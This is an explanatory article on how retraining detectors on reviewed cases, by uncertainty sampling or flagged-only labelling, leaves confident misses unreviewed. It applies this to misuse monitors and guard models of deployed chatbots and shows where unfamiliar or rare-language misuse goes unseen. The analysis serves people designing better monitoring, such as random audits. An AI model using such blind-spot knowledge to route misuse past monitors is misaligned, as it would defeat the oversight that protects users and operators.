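# Blind spots left by uncertainty-driven retraining, and what they mean for monitors of deployed AI systems

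## How detectors are retrained on reviewed cases

A detector is a classifier that sorts cases, such as emails, card payments, program files, web pages or messages to a chatbot, into harmful and harmless. Usually far too many cases arrive for people to read them all, so the detector scores everything, people review a small selection, and engineers retrain the detector on their decisions. In many systems the detector's own scores largely determine which cases the reviewers see. This saves labour, but if the detector gives a harmful case a score close to zero, the case may never reach a reviewer, and the next round of training then has nothing to correct the score with. Monitors, the classifiers or AI judges that score the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed AI system for misuse, are detectors too and may have the same weakness.

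### Scores, flags and errors

A detector reads a description of a case and returns a score from 0 to 1, the probability that the case is harmful. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) gives the example of a firm whose model gives web pages a "hate score", which the firm uses to keep advertisements away from racist and antisemitic content. Chatbot monitors work in much the same way. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines guard models, which are language models trained to judge a user's message, alone or together with the chatbot's reply. A guard model answers in words, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a category of harm if the answer is "unsafe". To get a score, Liu and colleagues rescaled the raw numbers that the model assigns to the two words into probabilities that sum to one.

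The operator then picks an alarm threshold, most simply 0.5. The detector flags every case that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest. A flagged case is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is harmless. A passed case is a true negative if it is harmless and a false negative, or miss, if it is harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful cases that the detector flags.

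Suppose a million cases arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The detector flags 1,200 cases, of which 800 are harmful. Its precision is 800/1,200, or 67%, and its recall is 800/1,000, or 80%. The other 200 harmful cases are among the 998,800 it passed. Accuracy would be of little use here, since a detector that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. Lewis and Catlett, in *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*, encountered this problem when they trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of news headline. On the rarest kind, a rule that rejected every headline had an error rate of 0.077%, and none of the trained classifiers in their comparison had a lower one.

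Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can work out precision by reading the flagged cases, but recall also depends on the number of misses, which are among the passed cases that nobody has read.

### The retraining loop

Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, draws the procedure as a cycle, and Lewis and Catlett print it as an algorithm of a few lines. For a detector in service it runs like this:

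1. The current detector scores the traffic that has arrived since the last round.
2. A selection rule picks cases for review, up to the label budget, which is the number of cases that reviewers can judge in the period.
3. Reviewers read those cases and label each one harmful or harmless.
4. Engineers add the new labels to the old ones and train a new detector on the whole set.
5. The new detector replaces the old one and scores the next period's traffic.

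The procedure is active learning when the current model helps choose the cases in step 2. Step 4 is ordinary training. Settles describes adding the new labels to the old ones and then training in the standard way. This usually means that training does not adjust for how the new cases were chosen.

Lewis and Catlett ran this loop on news headlines. For each of ten categories, they started from three headlines in the category, trained a fast classifier, and applied it to a pool of about 319,000 headlines. In each round they took the two headlines that scored just above 0.5 and the two just below, looked up the labels a news agency had already assigned instead of having people read them, and trained again. After 249 rounds they had 999 labelled headlines. In nine of the ten categories, decision rules trained on those 999 made about as few errors as rules trained on 10,000 mostly random headlines,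 or fewer. The 999 contained disproportionately many headlines from the rare target category, so the result held only when training weighted a false alarm at least three times as heavily as a miss.

Operators have to keep retraining a deployed detector on newly reviewed cases because of drift, which means that the kinds of cases that arrive, and the kinds that are harmful, change over time.

The label budget matters because labels are often slow or expensive to obtain. Some are free, as when people mark unwanted email as spam, but Settles cites an estimate that annotating speech sound by sound takes 400 times as long as the recording. It also matters whether mistakes come to light without a review. A cardholder will eventually complain about a payment she did not make, but Attenberg and colleagues point out that a firm that approves a page of hate speech may never learn of its mistake.

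All of this is worse when the target is rare. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages and imagine a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class. (They write "95% error rate", but their arithmetic only works for 95% accuracy.) The classifier misses one hateful page in twenty, so a person reading pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find a single miss, and would also see roughly 1,000 false alarms. A reliable label often takes more than one reader, which multiplies the work again.

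### Three ways of choosing cases

In the example of the million cases, we now assume that reviewers can judge 500 a day. We also assume that 120 of the 200 misses score between 0.3 and 0.5, and that the other 80 all score 0.02. Those 80 are of one kind, such as harmful requests in a language that the training data hardly covered, and 3,920 harmless cases also score 0.02.

A random audit selects cases for review by chance, with known probabilities, so it can reach cases at any score from 0 to 1. But it has only 500 reviews to spread over a million cases. If every case has the same chance of selection, the audit finds, on average, one harmful case every two days, one miss of any sort every ten days, and one of the 80 every 25 days.

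Uncertainty sampling sends reviewers the cases the model is least sure about, which with two classes are those that score nearest 0.5. Researchers generally expect the model to learn most from these cases. They fall in an uncertain band around 0.5, whose width depends on the budget and on how many cases score there. Uncertainty sampling can find the 120 misses that score between 0.3 and 0.5, but it will find none of the remaining 80 misses as long as 500 other cases score closer to 0.5 than they do.

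Under flagged-only labelling, reviewers see only cases that score at or above the threshold. In the example, they find none of the 200 misses, however many reviewers the operator hires. Learning theorists call this "apple tasting", because the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to eat it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit the first study of it to Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. The learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1, which for a detector means flagging the case. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, write the learner's history with a star in place of the label wherever it predicted 0. They still count a wrong 0 as a mistake, but the learner receives no feedback about it.

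The overlap between flagged-only labelling and uncertainty sampling depends on the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, most cases in the uncertain band pass unflagged, so uncertainty sampling can still select them for labelling but flagged-only labelling leaves them out. A threshold of 0.01 would flag the 80 requests in the neglected language, along with at least 3,920 harmless cases.

### Confident misses and blind spots

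A confident miss is a harmful case that the detector scores as safe with high confidence. "Confidence" here means only how far the score lies from 0.5, and the threshold for high confidence is a convention. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, report that earlier two-class studies typically set the threshold at 65%, a choice they call arbitrary.

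Much of the literature, including *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Unknown unknowns include confident false alarms as well as confident misses. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates the practical difference with photographs. If a model has low confidence about whether a picture shows a cat, a person checks it, but if the model has high confidence, nobody does.

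Confident errors can cluster. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a model can learn to go by colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues build their method on the assumption that errors caused by biased training data cluster in this way, and they cite earlier work by Attenberg and colleagues that observed it in practice.

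A blind spot is a kind of case that the detector gets confidently wrong and that its selection rule does not send for review. The term often refers to the confident errors alone, but the selection rule matters just as much for retraining. If a detector were confidently wrong about white dogs, they would be a blind spot under uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the detector is least sure about. Under a random audit, a reviewer would eventually see a white dog and label it, and the label could be used in the next round of training.

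In a tally of misses, two other kinds of error look similar to confident misses. A borderline error is a harmful case that scores just below the threshold, such as 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5. Uncertainty sampling is likely to send it to a reviewer, and retraining can then correct the error. A wrong human label occurs when a reviewer marks a harmful case as harmless. Assigning more reviewers to each case reduces wrong labels but doesn't help with a confident miss that is never sent for review. Wrong labels can also cause confident misses, because reviewers who consistently mislabel one kind of harm train the detector to pass it with confidence.

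### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its scores match the frequency of harm, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are harmful. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where f(X) is the score of case X and Y is 1 if the case is positive.

A calibrated detector can still go badly wrong at low scores. In the running example, 4,000 cases score 0.02, and 80 of them, exactly 2%, are harmful. The detector is perfectly calibrated at that score, yet it misses all 80, which are the requests in the neglected language. The scores and labels would be the same if the 80 harmful cases were scattered among the 4,000 with no pattern, so no measure that uses only scores and labels can distinguish the two situations.

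*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) makes the same point with a medical example. If a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, 60% of them have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. Grouping loss is the error that comes from this variation in true probabilities among people with the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found it in modern image and language models, notably when the data differed from the training data.

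A calibrated detector should make some confident misses, because two in a hundred of the cases it scores at 0.02 are expected to be harmful. Maurer and Bennette argue that finding those two shows only that the model performs as expected. They would rather search for places where errors exceed the rate that the scores imply. The neglected language is one such place, because all 80 requests were harmful when the scores predicted 2%.

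Many monitors are not calibrated even on average. Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and took a weighted average of the gaps. The best model for user messages had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for chatbot replies had one of 11.4. On one test set, several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which would leave few cases in the uncertain band. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

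A stricter property, multicalibration, requires the scores to be right on average within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. Hundreds of models at Meta use a method from Tax and colleagues that searches for miscalibrated groups defined by features an engineer lists. If language were one of those features, the method could in principle find the 80 requests, but it learns from labelled cases, which Tax and colleagues assume are a random sample. They also warn that where labels are scarce, a small group of low-scoring cases may happen to contain only harmless labels, and the algorithm can then improve its fit by pushing that group's scores towards zero. To reduce this risk, they limit how finely the algorithm may divide cases with extreme scores. If reviewers see only the uncertain band, or only flagged cases, the detector has hardly any labels for cases scored 0.02.

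## Why uncertainty sampling does not query confident errors

Uncertainty sampling needs a formula for how unsure the model is about a case. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) lists three widely used ones. Let p₁ be the probability the model gives the most likely class, and p₂ the probability it gives the runner-up.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁. The rule selects the cases where it is largest.
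- Margin is p₁ − p₂. The rule selects the cases where it is smallest.
- Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all classes. The rule selects the cases where it is largest.

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank cases in the same order, starting with the scores closest to 0.5. If d is the distance of the score from 0.5, then p₁ = 0.5 + d and p₂ = 0.5 − d. Least confidence becomes 0.5 − d, margin becomes 2d, and entropy becomes −(0.5 + d) log(0.5 + d) − (0.5 − d) log(0.5 − d). The slope of entropy in d is log[(0.5 − d)/(0.5 + d)], which is negative for any d above zero, so entropy falls as the score moves away from 0.5.

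| Score | Distance from 0.5 | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.469 |
| 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.021 |

The formulas can rank cases differently when there are three or more classes, as with a monitor that chooses among several categories of harm. All of them still rank a confident miss near the bottom, because when p₁ is close to 1, least confidence and entropy are close to zero and the margin is close to 1.

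A harmful case that scores 0.002 ranks behind every case in the uncertain band, so it goes unlabeled and engineers retrain the detector only on the labels of other cases. Those labels can still raise or lower the scores of later cases like this one, but only through shared features. If the case is in a rare language, and the few uncertain cases in that language turned out to be harmless, retraining may push the score even lower. Unless the new score lands in the uncertain band, similar cases will go unlabeled in the next round too.

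### A day of traffic

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 cases a day and reviewers can judge 500 of them. Of these 100,000 cases, 100 are plain misuse and score near 1. Another 600 fall in the uncertain band, and 300 of those are misuse, with 200 scoring above the threshold of 0.5 and 100 below it. The other 99,300 all score about 0.002, including 200 cases of an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

| Group | Cases | Misuse | Misuse found by uncertainty sampling | Misuse found by random choice |
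|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored near 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uncertain band | 600 | 300 | about 250 | 1.5 |
| Scored about 0.002 | 99,300 | 200 | 0 | 1 |

Uncertainty sampling uses all 500 reviews inside the band and finds none of the 200 confident errors. Random choice gives every case a 0.5% chance of review, so it finds about one confident error a day, and on 37% of days it finds none. An operator might still prefer uncertainty sampling because, as the table shows, it gives reviewers about 250 cases of misuse a day to label, while random choice gives them three.

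Increasing the review budget barely helps find the 200 confident errors. With 1,000 reviews a day, uncertainty sampling would cover all 600 cases in the uncertain band and use the other 400 reviews on cases with extreme scores. If nothing distinguishes the 200 errors from their neighbours at 0.002, those 400 reviews would find fewer than one of them a day on average.

The monitor initially flags 300 of the 600 cases of misuse, a recall of 50%. If retraining taught it to sort the uncertain band perfectly, it would flag 400, and recall would rise to 67%. Recall could rise further only if the scores of the unfamiliar kind of misuse changed. Judged only on the reviewed cases, the monitor would appear to no longer miss anything.

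A calibration check would not detect the problem either, for the same reason as with the requests in the neglected language. A score of 0.002 is right on average, because 200 out of 99,300 is about 0.2%.

After 30 days, reviewers have judged 15,000 cases, but they have labelled none of the 6,000 cases of unfamiliar misuse that the monitor passed. If they had judged 15,000 cases chosen at random, they would have labelled about 30 of those 6,000.

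### A worse boundary, however many labels

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which labels near the decision boundary never correct a model's confident errors, however many are collected.

The cases lie along a line in four groups, which contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data from left to right. The detector is a single cut-off point that labels everything to its right harmful and everything to its left harmless. Group 1 is entirely harmless, while groups 2 and 4 are entirely harmful. Group 3, which lies about midway between the two large groups, is harmless in its left half and harmful in its right half.

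No cut-off classifies all the data correctly. The best one lies between groups 1 and 2, where the only errors are false alarms on the left half of group 3, which makes up 2.5% of the data. A cut-off in the middle of group 3 classifies that group correctly but misses all of group 2, giving an error of 5%.

The learner starts with a few cases drawn at random. The outer groups hold 90% of the data, so ten random cases have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all coming from them. When they do, the learner puts its first cut-off roughly halfway between the outer groups, inside group 3. It then requests the label of the case closest to the cut-off, which is also in group 3. Each new label shifts the cut-off slightly, and the next query again falls in group 3. The cut-off settles in the middle of group 3 with an error of 5%, and no query ever reaches group 2. The learner is therefore not consistent, the statistical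 term for a learner that approaches the best classifier of the type it can represent when given unlimited labels.

Finding the error later may not be enough either. Suppose that after 1,000 queries someone happens to review one case from group 2 and labels it harmful. By then, roughly 500 of the labels are for harmless cases from the left half of group 3. Moving the cut-off to the left of group 2 would correct one labelled case but misclassify about 500 others, so training that weights all labels equally will leave the cut-off where it is. In the actual traffic, however, group 2 is twice as large as the left half of group 3, so the move would halve the error. A detector that could draw several boundaries would not face this choice, although it would still need the label from group 2.

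Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse when data have many features than when they have only one, because there are more places where a group can be overlooked.

### Missed clusters and missed classes

The same thing happens with real text. A topic may consist of several separate clusters of documents, and active learning can sharpen the boundary around one cluster without ever sampling another. Later authors credit the name "missed cluster effect" to Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), who studied classifiers trained by active learning in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*. Their follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, reports that after 100 rounds on a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters.

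The follow-up also gives results by category. It randomly split 400,001 stories into a training pool and an evaluation set, and used 43 categories that ranged from 0.004% to 47% of the stories. For each category, it started with five stories that belonged and five that did not, then ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling with a linear classifier. In 12 of the 43 categories, the resulting classifier had precision above 80% and recall below 30%; in one of these, precision was 84% and recall was 23%. An operator who checked only the flagged cases would have thought these classifiers were good detectors.

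Low recall alone does not prove that active learning missed a cluster, since some categories were so rare that any method would have had little to learn from. There is better evidence for the category GVIO, where a classifier trained on all the labels reached a recall of 77%, against 54% for uncertainty sampling after 200 rounds. Velipasaoglu and colleagues also searched the unlabelled stories for words characteristic of the labelled ones. After 50 rounds, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in the stories they retrieved as in the whole pool, and the classifier was wrongly rejecting most of those relevant documents.

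Schütze and colleagues conclude that the bias in an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a class at all. They give evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias and identify the classes the classifier has learned, but they also describe some situations in which active learning can succeed.

In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) examined a special case that is easier to measure, the "missed class effect", in which the learner overlooks a whole class. Their classifiers had to find two kinds of names in text, one common and one rare. In the hardest test, the common kind was cancer terms and the rare kind was people's names. The two looked different and never appeared in the same sentence, and words in cancer terms outnumbered words in people's names by 9.4 to 1.

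Tomanek and colleagues started each run with 20 labelled sentences, either chosen at random or selected to contain only the common kind of name, many of the rare kind, or no names at all. Uncertainty sampling by margin then added either 200 single words or 20 whole sentences per round. In the run they show for each method on the hardest data, starting from sentences without names, the classifier learned nothing about the rare kind for more than 4,000 words when selecting single words, and for almost 30,000 words when selecting sentences. Throughout, it was highly confident about the rare names, and wrong. It was already doing reasonably well on the common kind, so an engineer who stopped there might have been satisfied. By simple proportion, 4,000 words drawn at random from this collection would have included about 23 of the rare kind.

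Both runs eventually recovered. Occasionally the classifier mistook a rare name for an uncertain case of the common kind and selected it for labeling. The label lowered the classifier's confidence about similar names, so it selected more of them, and performance on the rare kind then rose steeply.

Selecting whole sentences almost eliminated the missed class effect in a collection of biomedical texts, where 26% of the sentences with a common name also contained a rare one. A sentence selected because of an uncertain common name therefore often added a label for a rare name too. The effect persisted when single words were selected from the same texts. Misuse monitors might benefit in a similar way if reviewers labelled the whole conversation around an uncertain message, provided the unfamiliar misuse occurs in the same conversations as uncertain messages.

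### Why the starting data matter

Mussmann and Liang, in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain why a run can end in such different places depending on where it starts. The zero-one loss is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong. Training does not usually minimise it directly, because doing so is computationally intractable. Engineers instead minimise a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, which penalises each labelled case according to how far it lies on the wrong side of the boundary and, more mildly, if it lies only just on the right side. Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps, each in a direction that reduces it.

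If the boundary moves by a tiny amount, the classification changes only for cases that lie right at it. The slope of the error rate therefore depends only on those cases, and they are the ones that uncertainty sampling selects. Mussmann and Liang show that as the supply of cases to choose from grows, the expected gradient of the training loss on the selected case approaches

−ψ′(0)/b(θ) × ∇Z(θ).

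Here θ is the model's parameters, Z(θ) is the error rate over all cases, ∇Z(θ) is its gradient, b(θ) is the density of cases at the boundary, and ψ is the training loss. For the logistic loss, ψ′(0) is −1/2, so the expression is a positive number times the gradient of the error rate. Retraining also multiplies the step by a matrix (hence "preconditioned"), which can change the step's direction. The step still lowers the error rate on average if the penalty on large parameters is strong enough and the gradient isn't already close to zero.

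Uncertainty sampling reduces the error rate, in a sense more directly than ordinary training does. But it moves the boundary in small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small move lowers the error rate even though a large one would. A cluster far from the boundary adds nothing to the slope of the error rate, however many errors it contains. In Mussmann and Liang's account of Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the cut-off in the middle of group 3 is a local minimum, and the errors in group 2 are too far away to shift it.

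Mussmann and Liang's illustration has four clusters in a plane, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, and a classifier that can draw only one straight line. There are four local minima, each of which misclassifies one cluster, so their error rates are a little over 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Ordinary training on all the data gives an error rate of 18%. Mussmann and Liang started uncertainty sampling from two labelled points, one from each class, and different starting points led to all four minima. The best outcome had an error rate 8 points lower than training on all the data, and the worst had one 22 points higher.

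They then tested logistic regression on 25 real datasets, using starting sets of 2 to 7,000 cases and ten runs for each size, for a total of 3,250 runs. Both the average error and the variation between runs fell as the starting set grew. On most of the datasets, uncertainty sampling ended with a higher average error than random sampling for most sizes of starting set. They were studying where the learner finally settles, so these results do not contradict the savings that Lewis and Catlett found with their first 999 headlines.

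Mussmann and Liang recommend a large starting set, and a deployed monitor usually has one. But the set helps here only if it contains the kind of case in question. The unfamiliar misuse in the example makes up 0.2% of traffic, so a random set of 500 cases has a 37% chance of including none of it. With 2,000 random cases that chance drops to 2%, but the set would contain only about four examples. If the misuse first appears after deployment, no starting set drawn earlier can include it.

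### When labels near the boundary correct distant errors

A serious objection to this argument is that retraining changes the whole model, so labels near the boundary may shift the scores of distant cases until some become uncertain and reviewers see them. Tomanek and colleagues observed this effect. Several theorems also show that some forms of uncertainty-based learning reach the right answer, so their assumptions are worth examining.

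Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) analyse a very simple learner in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*. Each case is a number on a line, and the learner places its boundary halfway between the averages of the labelled cases in two classes. At each step, the learner requests the label of a case exactly at the boundary and adds that case to its class, which moves the class average towards the other one. They prove that the gap between the averages shrinks to zero, so the boundary always settles somewhere.

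Whether the learner settles on the true boundary depends on whether the classes overlap. If no value can belong to both classes, a case to the right of the true boundary never gets the left-hand label, so the averages stay on their own sides and close in on that boundary. If the classes overlap, a run of unlikely labels can drag one average past the true boundary, and the learner can never recover because the averages only move inwards.

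With a fixed collection of cases, the damage is temporary, because reviewers eventually label everything and the result is the same as with random sampling. A monitor keeps receiving new cases, so its reviewers never label them all. In the example, 99,500 cases go unread each day and another 100,000 arrive the next. Penzel and colleagues argue that the problems of an unlimited supply of cases apply approximately whenever the label budget is small and the pool is vast.

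Raj and Bach prove convergence for linear models with many features under a different selection rule. Their learner requests a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|θᵀx|), where |θᵀx| measures how far the case lies from the boundary and the constant μ sets how strongly the rule favours uncertain cases. If some linear rule separates the two classes with a margin, the expected error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of cases seen. With noisy data, an error proportional to the noise may remain.

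The important feature of this rule is that the probability of querying a case never reaches zero. In practice, this may add little. If |θᵀx| is the log-odds of the score, a score of 0.002 lies 6.2 units from the boundary. If the band's 600 cases are also spread evenly in log-odds between scores of 0.3 and 0.7, μ has to be about 37 to keep the rule within 500 reviews a day. The rule would then use roughly 430 of the 500 reviews on cases that score 0.002 and find about 0.9 of the 200 a day, hardly different from a random audit. The theorem holds for every positive μ, but the guaranteed error grows roughly with the square of μ once μ is large. In one of their tests on synthetic data, Raj and Bach used a μ of 4, and the learner requested labels for 40,000 of 200,000 cases, or 20%, while the monitor's reviewers can cover only 0.5%.

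Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes another family of methods that converge. They track every classifier that is still plausible given the labels so far, and request a label whenever those classifiers disagree about a case. In the four-group example, a starting sample from the outer groups leaves every cut-off between those groups plausible. These cut-offs disagree about group 2, so the learner soon requests a label there.

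These methods define confidence as agreement among all the plausible models, which is much harder to obtain than a high score from one of them, and also harder to compute. In the simplest version, the learner trains twice for each incoming case, once with each possible label, and requests the true label if it can fit the data both times. A monitor would need up to 200,000 training runs a day, and a network flexible enough to fit either label would send almost every case to the reviewers.

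These results give no guarantee for the common practice of labelling only the most uncertain cases under a small budget. Whether those labels help with unfamiliar misuse depends largely on shared features. If the misuse is an old kind of request in new wording, and the model represents both similarly, labels for the old kind may well raise the scores of the new. If the two have nothing in common, labels near the boundary provide little information about the new kind. Even when features are shared, a model that is too simple can fail, as the single cut-off does, because correcting its errors on one group creates errors on another.

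It's unclear how far this applies to monitors built on large language models. The experiments described here mostly used small linear classifiers, and the theorems do not cover training a whole deep network. Raj and Bach's proof does extend to a linear classifier on fixed features, which would include one trained on the internal representations of a frozen language model. Penzel and colleagues likewise treat the last layer of a deep network as logistic regression on the features below it.

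A language model learns its features from a lot of text, so different wordings of one request are more likely to share features than they were in older systems. But Liu and colleagues found very high confidence in several guard models, which leaves more room for errors outside the uncertain band. In work on deep image classifiers cited by Penzel and colleagues, Sener and Savarese mapped which pictures uncertainty sampling had selected from a standard collection. The selections crowded into some regions and left others nearly empty, and the classifier trained on them did no better than one trained on a random selection.

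### Drift far from the boundary

Drift can create a blind spot in a detector that had none. In the four-group example, if group 2 is harmless at first, a cut-off in the middle of group 3 is perfect, and uncertainty sampling finds it quickly. If people then start using the kind of request in group 2 for harm, the error jumps from zero to 5%, but the queries continue to fall in group 3, where nothing has changed. Any old labels from group 2 make this worse, because they mark such requests as harmless and training still uses them. A change in group 3 would have shown up in the next few labels.

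Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues made this argument about data streams in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (2011). They tested selection rules that add some randomness to the choice of queries, so that the model also gets labels for inputs it is confident about.

The operator of the monitor in the example would have little warning. Suppose the 200 cases of unfamiliar misuse start arriving one day, replacing 200 harmless cases with the same score. The number of flagged cases, the size of the uncertain band and the share of misuse that reviewers find in it all stay the same. Before that day, every case scored 0.002 was harmless, so the score was slightly too high. Afterwards the score is almost exactly calibrated, but recall has fallen from 75% to 50%.

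## What changes when only flagged cases are labelled

An operator can end up labelling only flagged cases without choosing to. Reviewers read the alarms as part of their job, and engineers reuse the reviewers' decisions as training labels. This practice selects different cases than uncertainty sampling does, and it leaves a partly different set of errors uncorrected.

The monitor scores 100,000 cases a day. If half of the 600 cases in its uncertain band score above the threshold of 0.5, it flags 400 cases in total, and the reviewers, who have time for 500, read them all.

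| Group | Cases | Misuse | Misuse found by flagged-only labelling | Misuse found by uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored near 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uncertain band, above 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 200 | about 165 |
| Uncertain band, below 0.5 | 300 | 100 | 0 | about 85 |
| Scored about 0.002 | 99,300 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Flagged-only labelling finds more misuse than uncertainty sampling, with fewer reviews, but all 300 cases it finds were already flagged by the monitor. It finds none of the 300 cases the monitor missed, which include 200 of the unfamiliar kind and 100 that scored just under the threshold. Uncertainty sampling finds about 85 of those missed cases.

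Flagged-only labelling handles confident false alarms better than uncertainty sampling does. Suppose a hospital starts using the chatbot, and 50 harmless questions a day about lethal drug doses score 0.98. Reviewers of flagged cases see all 50 on the first day, and retraining can lower the score. Uncertainty sampling would leave them unlabelled for as long as cases in the uncertain band use up the review budget. Both rules overlook confident misses, so combining them doesn't help. If the operator gave the 100 unused reviews to the cases just below the threshold, reviewers might find about 40 of the borderline misses each day, but none of the 200 that score 0.002.

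### What a higher threshold costs

An operator who gets too many false alarms will often raise the threshold. At 0.9, the monitor in the example flags only the 100 cases that score near 1. False alarms fall from 100 a day to zero and precision rises from 75% to 100%, but recall drops from 50% to 17%.

The drop in recall also affects the next model. At the old threshold, reviewers produced 400 labels a day, 300 harmful and 100 harmless. Now they produce 100, all harmful and all for cases that the monitor scored near 1. The older labels stay in the training set, but they describe older traffic, and reviewers add no new ones for scores between 0.5 and 0.9. The operator therefore can't use recent labels to tell whether a lower threshold would flag too many harmless cases.

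Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make the monitor flag the whole band, including the 100 borderline misses. But it would then flag 700 cases a day, 200 more than the reviewers can judge. The monitor would have to flag all 100,000 to include the unfamiliar misuse.

### Why misses persist and false alarms do not

Suppose that 60% of messages of a certain kind are harmful, and that messages of this kind have nothing in common with any others. The monitor's score for them is then the share of labelled examples of this kind that are harmful. If the first training set contains ten such messages, there is a 17% chance that four or fewer are harmful. In that case the score is 0.4 or lower, the monitor passes every later message of this kind, and no new labels arrive to correct the score.

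If the first labels instead make the score too high, later labels correct it. When only 40% of the messages are harmful, there is again a 17% chance that six or more of the first ten are, and the monitor then flags messages it should pass. Reviewers label those flagged messages, and their labels bring the score back down towards 0.4.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) gives a general version of this argument. It studies a "greedy" learner, which refits its model after every round to all the labels it has, and which receives labels only for cases it predicts to be positive. Each case has a true value, and the learner should predict positive when that value is above a cut-off c. Each wrong decision adds a loss equal to the distance between the true value and the cut-off. Labels equal the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation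 of 1. One kind of case makes up a tenth of the data and shares no features with the rest. The learner starts with n randomly drawn labelled cases, n′ of them of this kind, and the kind's true value is c + τ, where τ is at most 1/√n′. Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected loss after T rounds is then at least proportional to (T − n)τ, so it keeps growing for as long as the learner runs.

With a linear model, the learner's estimate for this kind of case is the average of n′ noisy labels, so its standard deviation is 1/√n′. The true value is at most one standard deviation above the cut-off, so the estimate has at least a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off. If that happens, the learner gets no more labels for this kind of case, and labels for other cases cannot change the estimate.

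The theorem is about cases only slightly above the cut-off, where each miss does little harm, and a larger starting set narrows the range of affected values. Bad luck in a random sample will rarely give a plainly harmful kind of case a score below the cut-off. A more likely cause is that the starting data contained no cases of that kind, or that the kind was harmless when reviewers last saw it. But the second half of the argument still applies, because labelling only flagged cases provides no label of that kind to raise the score, whatever made it low.

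### Apple tasting and random checks

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied the same difficulty as a game called apple tasting, in which the learner judges T cases one after another and sees the true labels only of those it flags. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a packing plant where a worker tastes apples to find the rotten ones. A good apple can't be sold once it has been tasted, and a rotten one that nobody tastes goes to market. They give card fraud as a practical case, because a company has to investigate a payment to learn right away whether it is fraudulent.

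The remedy in the original work is to taste some apples at random even though the learner would pass them. Raman and colleagues give the resulting guarantee. Take an ordinary learner that sees every label and makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, however long it runs. Random tasting turns it into an apple-tasting learner whose expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The square root comes from a short calculation. If the learner tastes, with probability p, each case it would otherwise pass, it adds at most pT false alarms on average. It makes an average of 1/p misses for each one it discovers, and it needs to discover at most M₋ of them. The expected total is therefore at most M₊ + pT + M₋/p, which is smallest when p = √(M₋/T).

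Suppose the monitor could learn the unfamiliar kind of misuse from 20 labelled examples. Over a year of 36.5 million cases, the best p is about 0.074%, or 74 random reviews a day, which fits within the 100 daily reviews that flagged-only labelling leaves unused. Reviewers would find the twentieth example after about 135 days, when roughly 27,000 cases of this misuse would have arrived. Without random reviews, the monitor would miss all 73,000 that arrive in the year. Tasting a good apple always counts as a mistake in the game, but an operator can have a case reviewed without blocking it or raising an alarm, so random reviews mostly just take up reviewers' time.

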